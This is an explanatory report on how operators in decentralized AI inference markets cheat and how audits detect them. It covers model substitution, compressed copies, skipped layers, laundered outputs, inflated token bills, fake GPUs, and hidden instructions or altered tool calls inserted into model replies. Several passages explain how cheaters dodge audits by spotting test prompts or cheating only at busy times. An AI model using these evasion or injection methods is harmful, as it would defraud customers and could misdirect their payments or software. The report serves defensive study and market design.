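# Cheating by inference providers in decentralized compute markets, and the incentives that deter it

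## How decentralized inference markets work and why operators can cheat

In a decentralized inference market, people who own graphics processors (GPUs) earn money by running AI models for customers they have never met. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Most customers buy inference from companies with large data centres, but in a decentralized market a gaming PC in someone's bedroom or a spare server in a small firm may answer the request. A shared protocol, often with a cryptocurrency attached, matches requests to machines and pays the owners. Whoever runs the machine is the operator, also called a host, miner, node, worker or provider on some networks.

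These markets are still small. Seven crypto-native AI providers together processed 226 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day in October, 7.5 times their January volume (EconoTimes, *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October*, 2026). OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to outside providers, processes roughly 25 trillion a day, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). The 226 billion figure probably overstates how much work strangers' machines did, since about 87 billion of it belonged to Venice, which Miller describes as a reseller.

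Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home paid nothing, so participants had little motive to cheat. Bitcoin pays its miners, but they search for a number that is very hard to find and that anyone can check with one quick calculation. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that paid inference has neither protection, because payment gives operators a reason to cut corners and checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it.

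### Models, tokens and probabilities

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama and DeepSeek does with its V4 models. Decentralized markets rely on open-weight models because an operator needs the file to run the model. A checker, a party that re-runs or tests an operator's work, can download the same file.

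The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the most likely tokens when it is low. Software called the sampler then picks a token at random according to these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, always picks the most likely one. Engineers usually record probabilities as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.6. Some services return log-probabilities with the text, but many do not.

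Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the compressed copy fits on cheaper hardware and usually runs faster. But quantization also introduces rounding errors. aneralabs, a firm that finances inference companies, gives an example in which a model scores "yes" at 12.031 and "no" at 12.028, and rounding changes these scores to 12.02 and 12.03. If those were the only two candidates and T were 1, the probability of "yes" would fall from about 50.1% to 49.8%. That change would be almost undetectable under random sampling, but greedy decoding would switch from "yes" to "no", and the rest of the text could then change too because each new token depends on the ones before it.

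Differences in chips, batch size (how many requests a machine processes together) and the order of additions slightly change the model's scores for possible next words. Because of this numerical noise, two honest runs of the same model can produce different text, so a checker cannot require identical output.

### One request, from quote to payment

Lin and Zhang describe the steps of a transaction in unusual detail. Their Open Inference Market is a design, but an early version called BeeNet is live. One company still keeps BeeNet's accounts and runs its audits.

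Before a customer submits a job, such as translating a report, operators publish signed quotes listing their hardware, the models they can run, their hours and their prices. The router, which matches requests to machines, tests each new operator on questions with known answers. The customer names a model, the sampler settings, a deadline and a maximum price, and agrees that an outsider may read the text. The router then picks an operator and signs a job envelope containing a digest of the model's weights, the software versions, the settings, the price and a scrambled digest of the input. A digest is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. The customer and operator each keep a copy of the envelope so that the router cannot change the terms unnoticed.

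The operator runs the model and returns the translation with a signature. The router and operator then both sign a receipt that records the digest of the output, the number of tokens and the amount owed. After the receipt is in a public log, a fresh public random number determines whether the job goes to a checker. The draw comes after the receipt is logged because an operator who knew in advance which jobs would be audited could do those honestly and cheat on the rest. Even if the checker finds no problem, or nobody checks the job, the operator receives the payment only after a confirmation window (seven days at BeeNet). An operator caught cheating forfeits all pending earnings, along with any deposit.

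Other networks arrange the steps differently. Gonka's *Architecture* describes a network with no fixed router, in which one randomly chosen host relays the request to another. Ambient's *Network architecture* describes an auction, with the customer's fee held in escrow and checkers chosen at random in proportion to their stakes. In *Trust, but verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) describe the Gaia network, where checkers would send their own questions to every operator in a group that has agreed to run the same model, and look for the one whose answers differ from the rest, instead of re-running customers' jobs.

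A stake is a deposit that an operator or checker locks up, and slashing takes part or all of it as a penalty. In Lin and Zhang's design, the operator's unpaid earnings mostly take the place of a stake, so someone with one GPU and no savings can join. Many networks pay rewards and apply penalties at the end of each epoch, a fixed accounting period. Yuan and colleagues propose 12-hour epochs, after which an operator that the checkers flag as an outlier may lose several epochs of rewards or, if malicious, some of its stake.

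How well these measures deter cheating depends on three probabilities. The audit rate is the chance that someone checks a given piece of work. The detection rate is the chance that a check on cheated work exposes the cheating. The false alarm rate is the chance that a check wrongly flags honest work, and it is never quite zero because of numerical noise. To lower this rate, checkers often compare fingerprints, which are short records of the model's internal values or output probabilities, instead of text. Disputes can be settled by refereed delegation, in which several operators do the same task and a referee with little computing power re-runs only the step where their results diverge.

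Some chips provide another kind of evidence. They have a protected area that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner, and they can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software loaded into it. A customer can check the attestation before sending a prompt.

Without such hardware, the parties see very different things:

| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own prompt, the reply, the delay, the bill, sometimes log-probabilities | The weights in use, their precision, any change to the prompt on the way |
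| Router | Prompt, reply, quotes, timing | The inside of the operator's machine |
| Operator | Prompt, reply and everything on its own machine | Which jobs a checker will pick |
| Checker | Prompt and reply of the jobs it audits, any fingerprint, its own re-run | What the operator's machine really did |
| Public | Digests, receipts and payments | Prompts and replies |

The customer is in the weakest position. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, calls the interface the customer's "only window" onto what the provider served and charged.

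### What the promise covers

Whether an operator cheated depends on what it promised, and a model's name does not fully specify that. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation shows customers how to request "llama-3.3-70b-instruct" by name, with precision as an optional filter. The precision labels permitted in OpenRouter's *Quantization* range from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers, and also include "unknown".

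Suppose two operators both offer Llama 70B, one running the 16-bit file that Meta released and the other a 4-bit conversion of it. The second operator is cheating if it lists its service as 16-bit, but not if it lists it as 4-bit. If it lists the precision as "unknown" or leaves it out, a checker can show that the two services differ but has no grounds for a penalty. A 4-bit model may also be exactly what the developer published, since aneralabs notes that DeepSeek's official download page for V4 offers both 4-bit and 8-bit weights. A rule that punished every 4-bit endpoint would therefore also punish operators running DeepSeek's own 4-bit file.

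The promised model therefore has to be a full specification:

- the weights, down to the exact file
- the numerical precision, both of the weights and of the values computed from them, including the cache in which the model keeps its working notes on earlier text
- the prompt template, the fixed wrapping that turns a conversation into the format the model expects, with any standing instructions
- the sampler settings, such as temperature
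- the context length, meaning how much text the model can take in at once

Each item gives an operator room to deliver less. For example, an operator can run the right weights but silently drop the first half of a long document. Lin and Zhang's job envelope covers much of the list, but it has no separate entry for cache precision or context length, and a market designer would do well to add both. Gaia asks each operator to run one exact model file, which fixes both the weights and their precision. A digest of that file identifies what the operator promised to run, but it is not evidence that the operator loaded the file for a particular request.

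Zhou and colleagues define the obligation by behaviour instead. Write M for the model in the contract and S for whatever the provider really runs. For every input x in the agreed workload, the provider must satisfy

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M(x) are probability distributions over complete replies, D measures the distance between them, and ε allows for numerical noise. Because this condition compares distributions, a customer who sees only single replies cannot detect a breach of it. The second condition requires the bill c to equal the published price π for the tokens τ(x) that the service actually consumed.

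The two definitions can give different results. A carefully made 8-bit copy might stay within ε on every input, which would satisfy the behavioural definition but break a promise to run the 16-bit file. Some customers would not mind. But when a market charges more for higher precision, customers are paying for the precision itself. Such a market needs the stricter rule, which counts answering with any model other than the promised one as substitution, even if it is a compressed copy.

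### What operators can do, and why they would

An operator controls its own machine completely, so it can alter the serving software, keep several models loaded, switch between them from one request to the next and report whatever it likes about what it ran. It can also pose as several operators, because identities in these networks are cryptographic keys, which anyone can create for free. One person may hold a hundred keys, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In networks that draw checkers from the same pool as operators, that person may end up checking their own work.

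The usual assumption is that operators want profit, and margins are thin enough to make cheating tempting. Lin and Zhang estimate that at BeeNet's prices, an owner earns about 5.6 cents per million output tokens. Producing those tokens on a 350-watt card that serves one customer at a time, at 100 tokens a second, takes about 7.8 cents of electricity. At 400 tokens a second, with many requests in a batch, the electricity costs 1.9 cents. An operator with few customers therefore loses money on honest work. It can stop the loss by switching the card off, or reduce it by substituting a smaller, faster model. On another network, Darkbloom, the earnings of idle Macs' owners fell to $1.23 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*.

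Profit-seekers differ in how hard they try to avoid detection. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, distinguishes three levels of effort. An oblivious cheat swaps the model and never looks at the traffic. A filtering cheat recognizes known test prompts and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating cheat tries to make the cheap model reproduce the genuine model's answer probabilities. A defence that catches only oblivious cheats may stop working well once operators have read about it.

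The router can cheat as well as the provider, so either may be responsible for a bad answer. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), a dishonest router can pick a cheaper model, hide that it fell back on a second provider, alter the reply or report usage that never happened, all while returning a response that looks normal.

Some participants want more than the fee. The same paper cites a study of 428 routers that found malicious code inserted into tool calls, the commands that a model asks the customer's own software to carry out. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security firm Dragos planted unique fake credentials in two million prompts and waited for someone to use them. Three of the leaks came from break-ins at hosting providers. Another happened without a break-in, on a resale market that gives each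 request to the lowest bidder. Sellers there read customers' prompts in their logs and tried the planted logins one by one. They appeared to be individuals on home connections, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community.

Penalties work less well against such people. A fine deters a profit-seeker if the expected loss exceeds the gain from cheating. An operator who only cuts corners can gain no more than the cost of doing the job properly, but a stolen password can be worth far more. Lin and Zhang accept this limit and at first send outside operators only jobs that customers have agreed to let strangers read.

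### Why reputation and contracts are weaker here

Ordinary cloud companies could also swap models, and their customers rely mostly on contracts and on the companies' wish to protect their reputations. aneralabs, whose clients are inference companies, argues that a router such as OpenRouter can hold its providers to their contracts and that market forces do the same. This argument has some merit, because removal from a router hurts a company with a brand and a sales team. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Dragos findings, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model).

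It also took an outside team from July to November to produce the evidence. Model substitution leaves less evidence than theft does, because a customer who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell cheating from a good model's ordinary mistake. Ratings based on such impressions will be noisy. OpenRouter's automatic routing does not solve this problem, because it weighs price, speed, reliability and whether tool calls are well formed, and a smaller model can beat the promised one on price and speed. Even among named companies, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints did not match the developer's reference weights in a 2024 audit cited by Zhou and colleagues.

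Anonymity removes most of what remains of these restraints. Customers cannot sue an operator they know only by a cryptographic key, and an operator expelled from the network can return the same day under a new key, without its bad record. Requiring a stake partly solves this, because a new key starts with no deposit and the network can audit it heavily until its operator has something to lose.

Customers cannot set up most of the stronger protections on their own. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism against a dishonest provider needs the provider's cooperation. A market can require that cooperation as a condition of joining, whereas a single customer has little power to insist on it.

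## The ways to cheat and what each one saves

Most cheating operators make money by spending less on each answer, for example by running a smaller model or skipping part of the work. Others do the work but overstate how much the customer or the network owes them. An operator who tampers with an answer may earn nothing extra inside the market, because the profit comes from an advertiser or a theft victim.

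### Smaller models and compressed copies

The simplest cheat is to run a smaller model under the promised model's name. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of weights in use, so running the 8-billion-weight Llama instead of the 70-billion one saves almost nine-tenths of it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on checking hosted models, points out that the provider fills in the model name in the reply, so it can still match what the customer asked for. But the swap is detectable in the answer probabilities, because the two models assign different probabilities to the same words, and the smaller model often answers hard questions less well.

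A compressed copy of the promised model stays much closer to the original, and few customers would notice the difference in ordinary use. According to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published measurements on mid-size models, a 4-bit copy loses about one point on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and up to four on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

How much faster the copy runs depends on how busy the machine is. With one customer at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so smaller weights cut the time per token by a quarter to a half. With many customers in a batch, one fetch serves them all and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. This kind of copy then saves mainly memory, because it expands its weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Newer chips can multiply 4-bit and 8-bit numbers directly, which speeds up the arithmetic too.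 *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports about 1.6 times the throughput and 41% less energy with Nvidia's 4-bit format on recent consumer cards.

For very large models, memory can matter more than speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs at 16 bits. On four GPUs, the 16-bit weights leave room for only 213,000 tokens of customers' text, while a 4-bit copy leaves room for 8.2 million. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour, so an operator who secretly ran the 4-bit copy on four GPUs instead of the 16-bit model on eight would save about $43 an hour.

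*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking decentralized inference, notes that the rounding errors from compression can be tiny at each position but accumulate over a long text. A checker still has to distinguish these errors from numerical noise.

### A cost example

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, calculates the cost of a million output tokens as

cost = 1,000,000 × hourly price / (3,600 × tokens per second)

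He measured Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, on an Nvidia H100. At full load the card produced 5,319 tokens a second at 16 bits and 9,271 at 8 bits. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That price is for a slightly different version of the card but is close enough for an estimate.

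At 16 bits, the card produces 19.1 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 14.3 cents per million. At 8 bits, it produces 33.4 million, at 8.2 cents. The cheat saves 6.1 cents per million tokens, or 43%.

The saving is much smaller on the newer B300. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, measured the same Qwen model there with a different workload:

| Card and hourly price | Precision | Tokens per second | Cost per million | Saving |
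|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.74 | 16-bit | 5,319 | 14.3¢ | |
| H100, $2.74 | 8-bit | 9,271 | 8.2¢ | 6.1¢ (43%) |
| B300, $10.85 | 16-bit | 15,470 | 19.5¢ | |
| B300, $10.85 | 4-bit | 18,176 | 16.6¢ | 2.9¢ (15%) |

These figures understate the incentive to cheat when customers are plentiful, because a cheating operator also has more tokens to sell. Suppose the market pays 20 cents per million tokens. An honest operator with a fully loaded H100 takes in $3.83 an hour and keeps $1.09 after rent. An operator who serves the 8-bit copy instead takes in $6.68 and keeps $3.94, more than three times as much.

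Compressing the model saves almost nothing for an operator whose card is mostly idle for lack of customers, unless the smaller copy fits on a cheaper card. If one request arrives each second and each reply has 256 tokens, the H100 produces about 0.92 million tokens an hour at either precision, so a million tokens costs $2.97 in both cases.

### Shortcuts inside the promised model

An operator can also load the promised weights but store the model's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each token, with fewer bits. With long prompts and many customers, this cache can fill much of the memory, so shrinking it makes room for more customers. *SAW-INT4* (2026) reports that, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a 4-bit cache gave higher throughput than a 16-bit one under most loads. A digest of the weights file would not reveal this cheat, because the file is the promised one.

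*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model produced a reply, lists several more shortcuts. An operator can skip some of the layers that a model passes every token through. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so skipping eight would save about a tenth of that work. Models like Qwen3-30B-A3B send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and an operator can use fewer experts than the developer intended. Both shortcuts change the model's internal values on nearly every token, so a checker who can compare those values has plenty of evidence.

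Cutting the context is harder to notice, because the answer may still be good if the question concerns only the text that remains. The provider saves the computation and memory that the dropped text would have used. A customer can test for this by placing a fact near the start of a long document and asking about it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) found that services reselling access to models differed widely in how well they retained long contexts, and suggests silent truncation as one possible reason.

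Another shortcut abuses speculative decoding, a legitimate technique. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass a probability test and replacing the first that fails. If the operator follows this rule, the output has the same probabilities as the large model's own. A cheating operator keeps the drafts without checking them. Song also describes "laundering", in which the operator generates the reply with a cheap model and then runs the promised model over the finished text so that the internal values look genuine. Processing finished text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The remaining clue is that the text will include some words the promised model would rarely or never have chosen.

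Song's list also includes changing the standing instructions or lowering the reasoning effort, which is how much the model writes to itself before it answers. When customers pay per token, less reasoning also reduces their bill, so lowering the effort pays only if the operator charges a fixed price per request or bills for reasoning the model didn't do.

### Cached, copied and invented replies

A provider saves the most per request by running no model at all. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) warns that a node might return stored results while claiming the reward for full computation. Honest providers also use caches, but they store the model's intermediate computations for an opening that many prompts share, such as a long system prompt, and still generate a new reply each time.

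Replay can work well in networks that pay operators to answer test questions. On Bittensor, a crypto network of specialised markets called subnets, validators send miners invented requests when there are no customer requests, and score the answers about every 72 minutes. Crypto Pilote's *Synthetic data and anti-cheat solutions* describes how some miners memorise answers, copy them from other miners or pick only the easy questions. Crypto Pilote is a trade site and gives no measurements, so its account doesn't show how common these practices are.

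A reply is suspicious if it arrives much faster than the hardware could generate it, or if two customers who asked for random sampling receive identical text. Identical text is normal under greedy decoding. Validators can also send different questions to different miners, so that an answer copied from another miner doesn't match the question. Adding a random string to each request stops an operator from looking up exact matches, but probably not from looking up requests with a similar meaning.

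### Inflated token counts

Most markets charge per token, and the operator often counts the tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show that an operator can overcharge without changing the reply. A model's vocabulary contains short tokens as well as long ones, so the same text can be divided in many ways. If the model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the operator can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. Competition makes this worse, because an operator who advertises 80% of a rival's price but reports 1.25 times as many tokens earns the same per reply and attracts more customers.

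Requiring operators to publish token probabilities limits the fraud, because a model would almost never produce most of the odd ways of dividing the text into tokens. With one small Llama model at a high temperature, an operator using a simple algorithm could still overcharge by up to 11.2% when the sampler kept the tokens making up the top 99% of probability. The overcharge fell to 0.28% when the sampler kept the top 90%.

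Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. They prove that if the price of a reply is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to miscount tokens. But operators then earn less on text that takes many tokens per character. In markets for open-weight models, an easier remedy is for customers to recount the tokens themselves, since the software that divides text into tokens is public.

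Customers cannot check a bill by recounting tokens they never see. Commercial services often hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer but bill it as output (*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, 2025). *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed audits and found that a provider could inflate an honest $100 bill to about $1,569 without detection, because the audits relied on evidence that the provider supplied or influenced. Companies hide reasoning partly to protect their models from imitators. That reason does not apply to operators running public models, so a decentralized market can require them to include the full reasoning with every reply.

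The customer should also check how the bill is calculated from the token count. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* reports a billing gap of 62.8% at one reseller whose token counts were similar to everyone else's.

Neither recounting tokens nor charging by the character helps when the operator makes the model write longer replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. The simplest was a hidden instruction to elaborate. Every method made the average reply more than ten times longer, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. The tests used multiple-choice science questions, which normally get short answers, so the increase would probably be smaller for a customer who wanted a long report. The operator also has to generate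 the extra text, so the method is profitable only if the price per token exceeds the cost of generating it.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to detect the padding. They send each question in two separate prompts, one of which also asks for more detail. An honest service gives a much longer answer to that prompt, but a service that already pads its replies has little room to add more. With 20 questions, the test detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate below 2%.

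Chen and colleagues then tested 15 live services offering OpenAI's models, and seven failed. All four services offering GPT-4o mini passed with a score of zero, so the failures were all among the eleven offering other models. They say the failures do not prove deliberate padding. The thresholds came from tests on older open-weight models, and the results suggest that newer models may simply react differently to a request for more detail.

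### Hardware that does not exist

Some networks reward operators for connecting hardware, whether or not customers use it. In April 2024, people expected io.net, a marketplace for renting GPUs, to give free crypto tokens to those who had connected machines. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said people had tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheats had got past those tests too, and the final count was about 12,000 real, usable GPUs. Some of the fakes were virtual GPUs, and others were entries that people had added to the public list of nodes using leaked user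 IDs. All these figures come from the company, which critics were then accusing of overstating its size.

A fake GPU costs almost nothing to register but fails as soon as someone gives it a demanding job. An operator who registers one real card under two names is harder to catch, because the card passes any test it takes alone. Testing both names at the same time would expose this, since the card would have to split its memory and speed between them.

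Claiming rewards for a missing machine is easiest where those rewards come from newly issued tokens, because no paying customer is waiting for the machine to respond. Manifold's *No Such Thing As Free Gas* (2025) reports that speculation funded everything miners earned on Targon, the Bittensor subnet Manifold runs. They were then earning about $2.80 an hour for an H200.

### Tampering with the answer

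An operator can also run the promised model in full but change its output. It can add a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product or favour a political party. It can edit the finished text, or alter a tool call so that the customer's software installs a malicious package or pays the wrong account. Researchers have already found malicious tool calls on live routers, and these are probably the best-documented form of this tampering.

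Tampering saves no computation, but it can earn an operator far more than skimping on computation would. In the H100 example, a 1,000-token reply costs about 0.014 cents to produce, which is the most an operator could save by skimping on it. Redirecting a single $500 payment would bring in about 3.5 million times as much, possibly more than the operator's whole stake.

A checker who re-runs the agreed prompt has a good chance of noticing a hidden instruction, because the instruction affects the whole reply. A test that averages over a long reply can miss an edit to one account number, which changes only a few tokens. Song's system explicitly does not protect against such small changes when the operator has done all the computation.

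### Cheating only some of the time

An operator can cheat on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for all of a customer's traffic from diluting the traffic, where a weaker model answers only a share. Cheating on 5% of requests brings only 5% of the saving, but it is much harder to detect. Even if each check were perfect, checking 20 random requests would miss the cheating 36% of the time. Averaging the results also hides the cheating, so Chen and colleagues add up only the three most suspicious results out of 20.

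Cheating only under heavy load makes economic sense, because a compressed copy earns more only when customers are waiting. An operator might run the promised model all night and switch to the compressed copy at the busiest hour. A checker who tests only at quiet times would find nothing wrong, so the timing of tests should match real traffic.

An operator who runs the genuine model only for tests has to recognise them first. Published test questions, the checker's account name, or requests that arrive at regular intervals could reveal a test. Lin and Zhang's audits avoid these clues by re-running ordinary customers' jobs.

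An operator who switches to the promised model only for suspected tests needs about 175 gigabytes of memory to keep both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a 70-billion-weight model loaded. Loading one from disk for each suspected test instead causes a delay. An operator whose card is too small for the promised model can answer tests honestly only by secretly paying someone else to do it.

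## Testing an endpoint from the outside

A customer who suspects an operator of cheating can send prompts to its endpoint and study the replies. Anyone can do this without the operator's help, and researchers have audited dozens of AI services this way. The replies can show that an endpoint behaves differently from the promised model, but they rarely show why. An operator who detects the test can also stop cheating until it ends.

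### Simple checks

The most obvious check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open-weight models, 500 times each. The models could usually name their family or developer, but they correctly answered direct questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction usually made other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama.

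Benchmark scores are a weak test of whether a provider has compressed a model. In the same experiments, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on MMLU, compared with 78.17% for the original, and it scored higher than the original on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A provider that keeps its sampling temperature secret can also blame a poor score on the temperature.

Comparing text word for word would flag nearly every provider as cheating, including honest ones. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to two small models on several commercial services, using greedy decoding, and ran the same models themselves. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of numerical noise and differences in serving software.

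Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's writing from that of its 8-bit copy scored within two percentage points of guessing, even with 10,000 training examples from each. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. A single reply carries almost no trace of compression, so a useful test has to combine many replies.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical question of whether two sets of replies come from the same source. The auditor collects one set from a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's published weights running on the auditor's own machine, and the other from the suspect endpoint, using the same prompts and settings. In the main experiments, each set held 250 replies, ten for each of 25 prompts. Each reply continued a snippet of Wikipedia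 for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.

The auditor then measures how far apart the piles are. For any two replies to the same prompt, the similarity k is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

distance = (average k within the reference pile) + (average k within the endpoint's pile) − 2 × (average k between the piles)

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the genuine model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time. The endpoint's model answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two replies from the genuine model agree with probability 0.5, two from the endpoint with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the endpoint were running the genuine model.

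The distance between real samples is almost never exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. In a permutation test, the auditor pools all 500 replies, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the distance again. After 1,000 such splits, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the original. If eight splits did, the p-value is 0.008, and an auditor who accepts a 1% false alarm rate would declare the endpoint different. Gao, Liang and Guestrin mostly used a variant that draws new pairs of groups from the trusted model, which requires more replies but can detect more differences.

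At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. Replacing the whole model is usually easier to detect. A weaker version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, still caught every swap between unrelated models. But it caught a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B only 75% of the time, and an operator who wants to save money without attracting attention would probably choose that swap.

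Cai and colleagues had less success detecting 8-bit copies. The detection rate stayed below 20% for smaller models. The test worked better for larger models, but when the provider mixed its replies so that only a fifth came from the 8-bit copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

### The 2024 audit

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights in at least half of ten repetitions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

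Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were also less varied than the original's, which a lower temperature could cause without any change of model.

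Passing the tests did not prove that an endpoint ran at full precision either. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization. It was one of only two providers that had disclosed changes likely to affect their output. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper declares. The results are more than two years old and concern models that few customers would choose today, so they are useful mainly as the first careful evidence that named companies' endpoints often differ from the published model.

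### Shorter questions

Later tests used one-word answers instead of paragraphs. When language models are asked to choose at random, they favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 in all 30 tries, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* used ten such questions in four languages to fingerprint 165 models on OpenRouter in July 2026. Collecting the answers took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44.

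To measure accuracy, the paper split each model's answers into two halves, then compared pairs of halves from the same model and from different models. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where false alarms and missed differences were equally common. A cheaper version with about 120 requests had an error rate of 10.6%.

The test is accurate enough to choose operators for a closer look, but not to penalize them. Suppose a network has 1,000 operators and 50 of them substitute another model. If the test misses 7.3% of the substitutions and wrongly flags 7.3% of the honest operators, it would catch about 46 of the 50 but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest operators, so most of the flagged operators would be innocent. The error rate also comes from comparing different models, so it does not measure how well the test detects a compressed copy of the right one. The paper also left out models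 that must reason before they answer.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the battery to five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. They compared the tallies for each question with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between sets of counts, and combined the five p-values so that one very small value could decide the result. They tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another. In a closer study of four of the promised models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to record the genuine model's answers.

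The method can also estimate the share of requests that a substitute answers. In simulations where the substitute answered half the requests, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests an endpoint by asking obscure factual questions at the edge of what a model knows. The questions are chosen so that the model gives the same answer every time but other models often answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model repeats it reliably. In the paper's measurements, a model repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

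Before the audit, they ask the genuine model the questions again to see how often its answers change, and set a cautious upper limit for that rate. If the limit is 15% and the endpoint answers 100 questions, 15 mismatches would be unremarkable, but 22 would fail the endpoint, because the chance of 22 or more would be about 4%, below their 5% threshold. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense among 16 commercial endpoints, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. In simulations, a version that asks every question twice caught 95% of providers that used a substitute for only 15% of requests. These results are a big improvement on the 2024 test, but the substitutes were different models, which are easier to detect than 8-bit copies.

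### How often endpoints fail

Unofficial resellers have the highest failure rate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices than the developers or in places where the developers do not sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. From September to December 2025, the team audited eight models at each of three popular services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

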